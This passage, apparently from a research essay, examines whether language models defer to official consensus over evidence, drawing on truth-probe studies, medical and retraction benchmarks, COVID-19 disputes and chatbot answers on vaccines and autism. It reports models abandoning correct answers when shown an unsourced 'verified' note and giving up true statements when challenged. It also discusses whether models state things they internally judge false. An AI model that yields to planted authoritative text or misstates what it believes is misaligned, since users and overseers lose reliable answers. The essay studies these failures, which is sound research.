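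Older experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J support the same conclusion. Probes were somewhat more accurate than those models' own answers, which had led some researchers to say that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that when a probe and an answer disagreed, one of them usually had low confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were rare in two of the three datasets.

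### A probe that found Alice's opinion

Could a probe avoid the problem by doing without labels? *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and looks for a probe that treats the two consistently. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true, training minimises

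[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one, as they should. The second penalises a probe for assigning 50% to both. The hope was that few things inside a model besides its knowledge would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can bring both terms of the contrast-consistent search loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe that tracks Alice's opinion gives 1 to the answer she believes and 0 to the other, so both terms are zero whether or not she is right. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly point out that "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability just as well as "true" does.

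Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that probes trained without labels can detect a stated opinion instead of the correct answer. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. To each review they added a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, whom they introduced as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. They predicted sentiment no better when the only addition was a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", at the end of each prompt, and several of them sorted the prompts by that word instead.

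A plot of the model's activations showed two large clusters for Alice's opinions, with positive and negative reviews still separated inside each. The probes picked up whichever feature stood out most. Alice's introduction made her opinion prominent, and in an instruction-tuned model the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result. But an official position that a text repeats often could stand out in the same way.

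Labels help a probe ignore such distractions, as in the earlier experiments where a probe trained with labels recovered the right answers from models trained to copy Bob's errors, but they can't help if the labels themselves follow the authority. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes capture a model's own judgement of what is true, which can be mistaken. If a model has absorbed an institution's error, a probe may well classify that error as true.

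### Beliefs that used to be accepted

Experts once believed some claims that experts now reject. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used such claims to test truth probes. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. For comparison, they wrote other false statements on the same topics, which the character would have rejected.

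The models answered convincingly in character, but the probe scores hardly changed. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were accepted then and are true now scored 0.86. The role did make the character's own errors score slightly higher than comparable falsehoods. But the direction that separated the two was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe was not just tracking what the character would say.

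The models' behaviour was consistent with this. Sturgeon and colleagues had the fine-tuned models assert a claim in character and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models stood by 14.2% of the outdated beliefs and 64.9% of the true statements. The appeal to unnamed experts thus made them abandon about a third of the true statements but far more of the outdated beliefs, as one would expect if the models' own knowledge limits how far they defer.

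More intensive training can also change the probe's scores. Training models on a character's whole outlook raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by 0.12, and the models then defended 62% of those beliefs. Training on harmful medical advice, which makes models behave badly in general, raised the score for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

This is good evidence that a truth direction can still track truth when truth differs from what a character believes or from what experts once believed. It does not separate truth from today's consensus. Today's physicists also reject the aether, so a probe for "accepted by scientists now" would have given the same readings.

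### Why models accept a note but correct a document

These results seem to conflict with those of Zahraei and colleagues. A short note from an unnamed source overturned most models' correct answers, but summaries of an official-looking report on a familiar controversy often did not repeat its conclusion.

Part of the explanation may be how firmly the model holds its view. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a source is right 98% of the time. If the source contradicts a model that is 90% sure of its answer, the model's confidence should drop to about 16%, and it should switch. A model that is 99.9% sure should remain about 95% sure. Answering a trivia question correctly may need only the lower level of confidence, while models may be much surer that infants should sleep on their backs, because that advice appears in a great many texts. Several results fit this account. Source names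 had large effects on answers about invented entities, hints had large effects on algebra that models could not do without writing out the steps, and models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* were most faithful when they summarised contested claims, on which they took no firm position.

Training must also affect how much weight models give to a source, because how firmly they hold beliefs does not explain the differences between them. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate on the trivia, yet the note overturned twice as many of Grok's answers as of GPT's.

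The topic of a claim could also have its own effect, because developers train models to be careful about health misinformation and stereotypes but not about trivia. Models tended to resist misleading hints more in medicine than in algebra, though they also knew more medicine. Topic cannot fully explain the effect, since Zahraei and colleagues also found unfaithful summaries of plain factual claims, and much of the effect remained after they removed safety examples from the training.

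The difference in task is the main reason the two experiments' results clash, and the clash shrinks when one compares similar claims. The four models discussed in the earlier section faithfully summarised between 56% and 81% of rejected claims about plain facts. In the trivia experiment, seven of the eight models went along with the wrong note on 45% to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly. The facts, models and scoring all differed, so the similarity may be partly luck, but these results give no strong evidence that models defer less to a report than to a note. Going along is right in the summary task, because a good summary of a false report states its false conclusion, but wrong in the trivia task, where a good answer ignores a false note. A model that distinguished what a document claims from what is true would score close to 100% on summarising faithfully and close to 0%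 on going along with wrong notes.

Some of the models' trivia errors may come from the same confusion in reverse. Developers train models to base answers on documents they retrieve, and a user who supplies a "verified source" might reasonably expect the model to use it. The model may be reporting the source's answer without adopting it. Its activations could help show whether it is reporting the answer or adopting it, but the removal experiments do not, because the source direction could control either.

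A single experiment could separate the explanations by using the same claims, sources and models for both tasks:

| If the main cause is | Models should go along with the source less often when |
|---|---|
| Firmness of belief | They were more confident before seeing the source |
| Topic | The claim concerns health or stereotypes, at equal confidence |
| Task | They summarise the source than when they answer a question from it |

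Schuster and colleagues deliberately made their conflicting claims equally plausible, and they leave conflicts between more and less plausible claims to later work.

### When a source should change the answer

For an invented person's date of birth, the model has nothing to go on except the sources. Suppose a civil registry is right 90% of the time about birth dates and a social media user 60% of the time, and they give different dates. If one of them must be right, the odds in favour of the registry are

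(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6

or about 86%. A model that ignored the registry would be throwing away the only useful evidence it has. Preferring institutions here is deference, and it is also the best way to get the fact right.

When the model knows the answer, the evidence from a source has to outweigh that knowledge, and the note in the trivia experiment provides little evidence. It does not name the source, give a reason or identify who verified anything. Anyone who can put text in front of a model can write "verified", including someone who wants to mislead it. If people attach the word to false answers as readily as to true ones, it should not change the model's confidence. The 98% in the earlier calculation needs a basis, such as a named body whose record the model can recall, or a page that the system itself fetched from that body's website.

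Sometimes a model should abandon an answer it was sure of. Kumar and Chopra mention a museum's closing time, which may have changed since the training data ended, so a current page from the museum is better evidence than the model's memory. A capital city or the boiling point of water rarely changes, so a note that contradicts what the model knows about these is more likely to be wrong. Kumar and Chopra recommend changing a claim's source while keeping the claim fixed, then changing whether the claim is true, and checking that the model rejects false claims and still learns from correct ones.

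## Tests on questions where expert consensus changed

When experts give up a view because it was wrong, the question it answered looks like a separating case, one where the endorsed answer and the true answer differ. For example, a model that still gave excess acid as the cause of stomach ulcers would be repeating the doctors of the 1970s, while one that gave bacteria as the cause would seem to be following the facts.

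But today's doctors blame bacteria too, so, as with airborne spread, what a reply shows depends on when the model's training text ends:

| Training text ends | A model that tracks the evidence | A model that repeats the endorsed view |
|---|---|---|
| Before experts changed their minds | Gives the new answer, if the text contained good evidence for it | Gives the old answer |
| After experts changed their minds | Gives the new answer | Gives the new answer |

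Most published tests use models trained after the consensus changed, so they mainly measure how current a model is. A model that gives the new answer may only have learned the new consensus, and one that gives the old answer may have been trained on more old text than new.

Official bodies can also change position when the research has not changed, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did on vaccines and autism in 2025, so a reversal is not always a correction. Anyone who builds a test from reversals has to find out why each one happened.

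### 512 medical questions with new answers

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from changes in Cochrane's reviews of medical trials. They collected review abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once. The label changed for 512 of those, which form MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected all of its labels.

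One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. A 2011 review called for large, well-designed trials, so the old label is "not enough information". The 2019 update concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, perhaps only slightly, so the new label is "supported".

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for a label without giving them any documents. They marked the answers once against the old labels and once against the new ones, using F1 scores. For a single label, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the questions with that label it finds):

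F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the average over the three labels. The last column is the share of answers that matched the old label.

| Model | F1, old labels | F1, new labels | New minus old | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
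| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |

(Vladika and colleagues print differences of −1.5 for BioMistral and +2.9 for OLMo 2, which do not match their own scores.)

They conclude from these scores that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge, but the scores support only a weaker claim. Random guessing among the three labels would match the old label on a third of the 512 questions on average, and usually on between 29% and 37% of them. Only DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Mistral scored clearly above that range. Llama and OLMo matched the new labels more often than the old ones.

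A model's preference for one label could also produce much of the pattern. A program that always answered "not enough information" would match the old label on 46% of the questions, and its F1 difference would be −5.2. One that always answered "supported" would match the old label on 30%, with a difference of +4.8. Seven of the eight models have F1 differences between those two values. The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that wrong answers often cited old reviews, some more than ten years old.

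Every label in the dataset changed, so the 237 questions originally labeled "not enough information" all moved to a verdict, and the 160 newly labeled "not enough information" all moved away from one. The other 115 questions (22%) switched between supported and refuted, and only these are reversals in the ordinary sense. In the antibiotics example, the 2011 review accurately described the trials that existed then. A model that answered "supported" in 2011 could have been right about the drugs even though it misjudged the state of the evidence.

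Vladika and colleagues suggest that models retain old verdicts because older reviews appear more often in training text. They checked this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by searching the data for the title of every review. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, which have had less time to spread across the web. Yet OLMo 2 did better on the new labels, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

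When Vladika and colleagues gave the models the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, F1 on the new labels rose by 3.2 to 16.2 points across the five models they tried. PubMed includes Cochrane's abstracts, so the top result may sometimes have been the review that supplied the label. The gain shows that models can use a more recent source, but a deferential model would do this as readily as one that weighs evidence.

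### Whether models know when a view was accepted

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models know both what doctors recommend and when doctors began recommending it. To build their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, they traced successive guidelines from the same medical society on the same topic and used language models to extract 721 differences between old and current versions. Each difference became a multiple-choice question with the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong but plausible ones, and "I don't know".

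When asked about the current guideline, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B chose the current one 54% of the time and the outdated one 27% of the time. Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to the older guideline's year, which made the outdated recommendation the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidelines, depending on the model.

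The models did better on newer knowledge here, which seems to contradict the results of Vladika and colleagues, but both studies are consistent with models learning best what has been in circulation for years. A "current" guideline in TempoMed-Bench can date from as early as 2008, so it may have had years to spread through the training text. Accuracy on current guidelines also declined steadily the more recent they were, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ends.

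Guan and colleagues also tested whether models knew when a recommendation had changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether a model agreed with the old and the new recommendation according to the latest guideline at the time. A model that knew the history would switch from the old to the new in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the guideline pairs, GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, and three smaller models for none. The percentages fit a sample of 55 pairs, so GPT-5 succeeded on about two. The test is demanding, because a few stray answers among the 54 for each pair can spoil the pattern. But in 13% of cases GPT-5 endorsed the new recommendation and rejected the old one for every year, even those before the new one existed.

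Such a model has learned the current recommendation without learning that it was issued at a particular time. It cannot warn a user that the advice is recent or has changed twice before, and it will misjudge a doctor who followed the 2015 guidelines. A model that had learned only which treatment works would fail in the same way, since the facts about a treatment do not change when a medical society revises its guideline. These failures therefore do not show that the model defers to institutional consensus.

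Search tools gave limited help. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on past guidelines from 37.7% to 51.9%, but another set lowered its accuracy on current guidelines by about three points. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model found the right guideline but answered wrongly, apparently because it had also retrieved conflicting documents.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

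A retraction is a more abrupt change, in which a journal withdraws a paper it had endorsed. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, so that the models were more likely to have read about the retractions. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three models missed the same 125 papers.

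Even when the models identified a retraction, their explanations were often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but the official notice cited problems with how the paper described its materials, measurements and data processing. When the models denied a retraction, their answers often stated that the prompt did not mention one, which suggests that they relied on the prompt rather than on information learned in training.

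When asked about thousands of unretracted papers, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers. They reported problems far more often when Thelwall asked whether papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the papers from every journal he tried. How much a model appears to trust the same literature can therefore depend on the question.

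Retraction tests measure whether a model has learned that a journal retracted a paper, not whether it treats the paper's finding as true. A model could reject a claim based on good evidence without having learned of the retraction, or it could correctly report the retraction and still repeat the claim. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating a scientific claim despite later corrections, though one example does not show how often this happens. To test for deference, researchers would need to ask models about the findings themselves and compare answers across papers with similar evidence, only some of which journals had retracted.

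### Airborne spread of COVID-19

On 17 March 2020, eleven days before the WHO denied airborne spread, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published laboratory experiments by van Doremalen and colleagues in which the virus survived in fine airborne particles for three hours. This was a good reason not to rule out airborne spread, although it did not prove that people caught the disease this way, because a machine had produced the particles. A model that weighed the evidence would have been unsure.

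The CDC changed its position on airborne spread three times in under three weeks. On 18 September 2020, its website described airborne particles as a main route of infection. It withdrew the text on 21 September, saying that it had posted a draft by mistake, and on 5 October it acknowledged that airborne spread sometimes occurs. A labeller who relied on the CDC could have marked the claim that airborne particles are a main route of infection as true on 20 September and removed the label two days later.

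By the time the WHO adopted the word "airborne" in December 2021, studies of outbreaks, ventilation and air samples had independently made the case for airborne transmission much stronger. The example is useful because a tester can defend the new label with this evidence, without citing the WHO.

### The dispute over where the virus came from

The origin of the virus is a different kind of case, because experts still disagree about it. The main hypotheses are that it passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or that it escaped in a research-related accident. People often confuse the accident hypothesis with the separate claim that someone engineered the virus.

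In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the *Lancet* that condemned suggestions of an unnatural origin for COVID-19 as conspiracy theories. The following month, Andersen and colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not find any laboratory scenario plausible. In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its lowest rating to a claim that the virus was made in a laboratory. A joint WHO-China mission called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" in March 2021, although the WHO's director-general said the question remained open.

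In May 2021, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spillover were both still viable explanations for the origin of COVID-19. That month, PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on the claim that the virus was man-made, explaining that experts now disputed what its sources had told it, and Facebook stopped removing posts that made the claim. The status of these ideas changed from "false" to "unresolved", but none of this showed that a laboratory was responsible.

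Later evidence and official statements have not settled the matter. Studies published in 2022 found that early cases clustered around the Wuhan market, which supports an animal origin. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence, and in January 2025 the CIA said a research-related origin was more likely. The WHO's scientific advisers concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data they had requested. The 168 experts in a survey published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2024 gave a natural origin an average probability of 77%.

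Suppose a developer copied labels from prominent expert and official statements, and froze them at one of these dates:

| Date of the labels | "COVID-19 is airborne" | "A laboratory accident could have started the pandemic" |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | False | False |
| June 2021 | Probably true, though the WHO still avoided the word | Unresolved |
| January 2022 | True | Unresolved |
| July 2025 | True | Unresolved, with official bodies leaning different ways |

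Labels from April 2020 would have taught a model a false belief about airborne spread and unjustified certainty about the virus's origin. That certainty would be a fault even if the virus did come from animals, and a dataset with only true and false labels can't correct it except by dropping the claim. A model that defers to official bodies gets no clear answer about the origin today, because it first has to choose between the CIA and the WHO.

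### Models that have read only old text

A model cannot copy a consensus that formed after its training text ends. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot called LatGPT, trained on large amounts of church text. In 1543, a user asks it in Latin whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post gives three possible replies:

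- A dishonest LatGPT thinks Copernicus is probably right but denies it, to avoid angering a clergyman.
- An honest but deferential LatGPT believes that heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so.
- A truth-seeking LatGPT trusts astronomical observations over the Pope and replies that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

The post defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own learned beliefs through reasoning.

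Copernicus dedicated his book to the Pope, and the Church did not condemn his theory until 1616. His system also did not predict the planets' positions much better than the old one. The right response to the evidence in 1543 was therefore uncertainty, as in the truth-seeking reply. A test that accepted only a firm "yes" as correct would reward answers based on later evidence.

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, tried a version of the experiment. He trained a 110-million-parameter model on general books, filtered to remove passages about modern astronomy, and then on astronomical works from before Copernicus. He had it complete sentences such as one about why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards. The model mentioned a moving Earth in 5.7% of its completions, down from 8.3% before the training on old astronomy. Some of the general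 books were fairly recent, so traces of modern astronomy may have survived the filter. Most of the completions were only partly coherent.

De Bernardis then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, on the same premodern astronomy texts. The model wrote much more often in the premodern style, with celestial spheres and epicycles. But within each style, premodern and modern, the share of completions that put the Earth at the centre barely changed. Geocentric answers became more common mainly because the model used the premodern style more often. This fits the idea that training on a body of text can teach a model whose style to imitate without changing much else.

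*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that asking a modern model to pretend it lives in the past produced unconvincing results, and that only training on period text guaranteed freedom from later ideas. The paper's own model, GPT-1914, was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, but it was small and wrote less fluently and cogently than writers of the time.

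Larger models followed in 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They also compared several such models. The table shows how many historical events each chat version could date and explain, and how well each version without chat training did on hard school science questions.

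| Model | Text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 23.9% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6% on the science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. If one of the historical models sided with a mistaken consensus, it would most likely be because the model could not follow the argument against that consensus. Detecting deference would require a model that can reach the right conclusion when nobody has endorsed the wrong one.

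Information from after the cutoff date can also enter the training data. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie has information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, even though it scored 0.0% on later events in the table. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's later information to journals that library records date by their first issue. A journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter with volumes from decades later, which is how the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

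Chat training can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this gives its behaviour a modern slant. A modern judge might also reward a modern attitude to authority, which would undermine a test of deference. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting each of TypewriterLM's training answers to common function words and words from the historical document it was based on.

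For now, researchers have to choose between a model with clean training data and a more capable one. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94.4 for Kimi K3. But Talkie's writing scored higher than theirs on a measure of authenticity.

The published results for Talkie and TypewriterLM mostly concern recall, leakage and general ability. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, and mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could work out general relativity. That would take genius, but a test of deference only needs a claim that people had already proposed and supported while most experts rejected it. Continental drift is a good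 candidate. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, pointing to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. Talkie's training text probably contains both his case and the geologists' objections.

Testing models on recent reversals in expert consensus requires models with recent training cutoffs. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of 13 models trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. The 2019 version's training data therefore contains nothing written after the pandemic began. These models fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, but researchers could compare how strongly the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions associate coronaviruses with airborne spread to see whether official statements changed the association before the evidence did.

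### A better test

A test of deference should start with evidence that was available before experts changed their minds. Researchers could collect the relevant studies up to a fixed date and give them to a model whose training text ends at that date. *Reconstruction* (2026) similarly tests whether models can recover the idea of a research paper from only the works in its bibliography, with identifying details removed. Removing the names of authors and institutions would help here too, because the model could not simply side with the most prestigious source. Researchers could then add the official position to these studies and measure how much the model's answer changes.

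These tests also need a way to decide who was right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) scores research questions by what the scientific community did afterwards. This avoids relying on raters' opinions and suits predicting which questions scientists will take up, but in a test of deference it would again make consensus, this time the later one, the standard of truth. A better test would use reversals that a later measurement or a successful treatment settled, as when antibiotics cured ulcers.

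Each reversed question needs a matched question on which the consensus held up. Sturgeon and colleagues took a related precaution with their outdated beliefs, leaving out anything still debatable today. For a test of deference, the matched questions should come from the same field and period, and the experts should have been equally confident about them. Researchers could then calculate:

discernment = share of reversed views the model rejects − share of matched views it rejects

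A model scores zero if it always defers to experts or always contradicts them, because it then rejects mistaken and sound views at the same rate. Only a model that can tell the mistaken views from the sound ones scores well. The test needs many questions because even with 115 of each kind, chance alone could shift the result by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

Scoring only the answers would miss well-founded doubt. In April 2020, a model might reasonably have thought that the WHO was more likely right than wrong about airborne spread, but less likely to be right than usual. The Brier score gives credit for this. If p is the model's confidence in the endorsed view, and o is 1 if that view was right and 0 if it was wrong, the score for each question is

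(p − o)²

and lower is better. The table compares three imaginary models, first on a test in which half of the endorsed views were wrong, and then on one in which 5% were.

| Model's confidence in the endorsed view | Correct answers, half wrong | Brier score, half wrong | Brier score, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 60% when it was wrong, 90% when it was right | 50% | 0.19 | 0.028 |

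All three models get half of the answers right on the balanced test, but only the last one responds at all to the evidence, and it has the best Brier score on both tests. The model that is always 50% sure scores better than the deferential one when half of the endorsed views are wrong, but far worse when few are, so researchers should also report results for a realistic mixture.

Even a careful test of this kind depends on old text being free of later knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the strongest evidence comes from questions nobody has yet answered, when the question, the available information and the system's configuration are recorded before the result is known. The origin of COVID-19 could be one such question. Researchers could record today how confident models are in each hypothesis, with and without the statements of the CIA and the WHO in the prompt.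 They could then score the models if decisive evidence appears, such as an infected animal from the market's supply chain or a laboratory record of the virus from before the outbreak.

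## What deployed chatbots do when official bodies and researchers disagree

When a government agency publicly disagrees with researchers, anyone can test which side a deployed chatbot defers to by asking it about the dispute, without training a special model. Agencies usually repeat what researchers have found, and in those cases a chatbot that defers to agencies gives the same answers as one that defers to researchers. Their answers differ when an agency contradicts the research.

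### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The CDC changed its website's position on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). Until then, the site had said that studies had shown no link between the two. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes the replacement: "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". The CDC's stated reason was that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

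According to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, devised the change. They had an employee in the acting director's office make it, without consulting the agency's specialists. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered it. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling it "just a lie" that scientists had tested vaccines and settled the matter.

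The research had not shifted to support his view. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, showed no link. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as the scientific consensus for decades.

The department defended the new text as a "common-sense update". Its spokesman argued that studies had not definitively ruled out an association, and that health agencies had ignored research on possible biological mechanisms. The first point is true in a narrow sense, because a study can limit how large an effect might be but cannot prove that it is exactly zero. In a Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, the estimated rate of autism diagnoses among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was 0.93 times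 the rate among the rest (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). An increase in risk of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with those figures. If this evidence does not justify saying "MMR does not cause autism", hardly any statement that one thing does not cause another is evidence-based.

The department has a better argument about other vaccines. In 2012, the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence inadequate to say whether the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. But a second Danish study, published in 2025, found no link between the aluminium in childhood vaccines and any of 50 disorders, including autism. The Atlanta Voice reports that the new CDC page leaves out the 2019 study and tries to cast doubt on the 2025 one by citing selected details from a supplementary table.

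So the evidence favours the researchers, though more strongly for some vaccines than for others. Several things that a chatbot might have learned would lead it to side with them:

| What the chatbot does | Its answer when asked whether vaccines cause autism |
|---|---|
| Defers to the responsible agency | Studies have not ruled it out |
| Defers to most researchers | No |
| Weighs the studies itself | No, and the evidence is strongest for MMR |
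| Rejects whatever sounds like a myth | No |
| Repeats the commonest answer in its training text | No |

A plain "no" is therefore evidence against deference to the agency, but it does little to distinguish between the other four. The CDC expressed doubt rather than claiming that vaccines cause autism, so a chatbot could adopt the agency's position just by hedging. An audit that counted only false statements would miss this.

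### What ChatGPT told people who asked about measles

In October 2026, nearly a year after the change, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania informally asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine. Ross (2026) reports in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* that the chatbot strongly recommended vaccination and said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. It also cited the CDC's advice to give two doses, the first at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years.

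ChatGPT relied on the CDC for the schedule but departed from it on autism. Some autism researchers make a similar distinction. Maureen Durkin, for example, told The Transmitter that she thought most of the CDC's information on autism was still accurate apart from the vaccine page. Eric Fombonne, who also spoke to The Transmitter, said by contrast that he would trust no CDC finding unless the agency registered its analysis in advance and released all the data. If ChatGPT was making a distinction like Durkin's, it was responding to how reliable the CDC was on each topic.

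The answers Ross reports could also come from older training text. The CDC recommended two doses and denied a link with autism for many years, and both statements appear all over the web. A model whose training data did not include the 2025 change would give the same answers. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes GPT-4 answering, before the change, that no credible scientific evidence links vaccines to autism. In checks in November 2023 and March 2024, KFF found that ChatGPT usually mentioned scientific evidence against false health claims without citing particular studies. The later answer is much the same as the earlier ones, so it may show only that one revised page did not outweigh two decades of text.

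The choice of vaccine also makes this an easy test. The CDC's new sentence concerns infant vaccines, and American children normally get their first measles dose after their first birthday. The evidence on measles vaccination is the strongest there is. A question about hepatitis B vaccine, which babies often receive soon after birth, would more directly test the disagreement between the agency and its critics.

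Another ChatGPT reply fits less well with a model that simply follows the evidence. Asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, ChatGPT said it would separate papers that documented real adverse effects from those that later work had contradicted or journals had retracted, but then listed none. The vaccine does have documented risks, including rare seizures caused by fever. ChatGPT mentioned these risks when asked how to persuade a sceptical relative, so caution about helping people refuse vaccines probably explains the omission better than ignorance does.

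A handful of answers cannot establish how often a chatbot sides with an agency. If it does so at a rate r, the chance that n independent answers all side with the researchers is

(1 − r)^n

If a chatbot shows the behaviour in 30% of its answers, asking once would miss it 70% of the time, and asking ten times would miss it about 3% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 299 answers, none of which show the behaviour. Most people who ask about vaccines will ask only once, so a rate of a few per cent still matters across millions of users.

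Larger audits do not isolate disagreements between official bodies and researchers. HealthDay (2026) describes one in which Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects, including vaccines. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, and 19.6% highly problematic. The researchers collected the answers in February 2025, nine months before the CDC changed its page, when official and expert views on vaccines and autism still agreed. The audit is a useful baseline for chatbots' health errors in general. No published audit seems to have asked the same vaccine questions before and after the change, and that comparison would now be hard to make because developers have also replaced the models.

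### A chatbot limited to government sources

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about federal services and information. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). The site promises answers only from official government sources, so the chatbot is designed to defer to official bodies.

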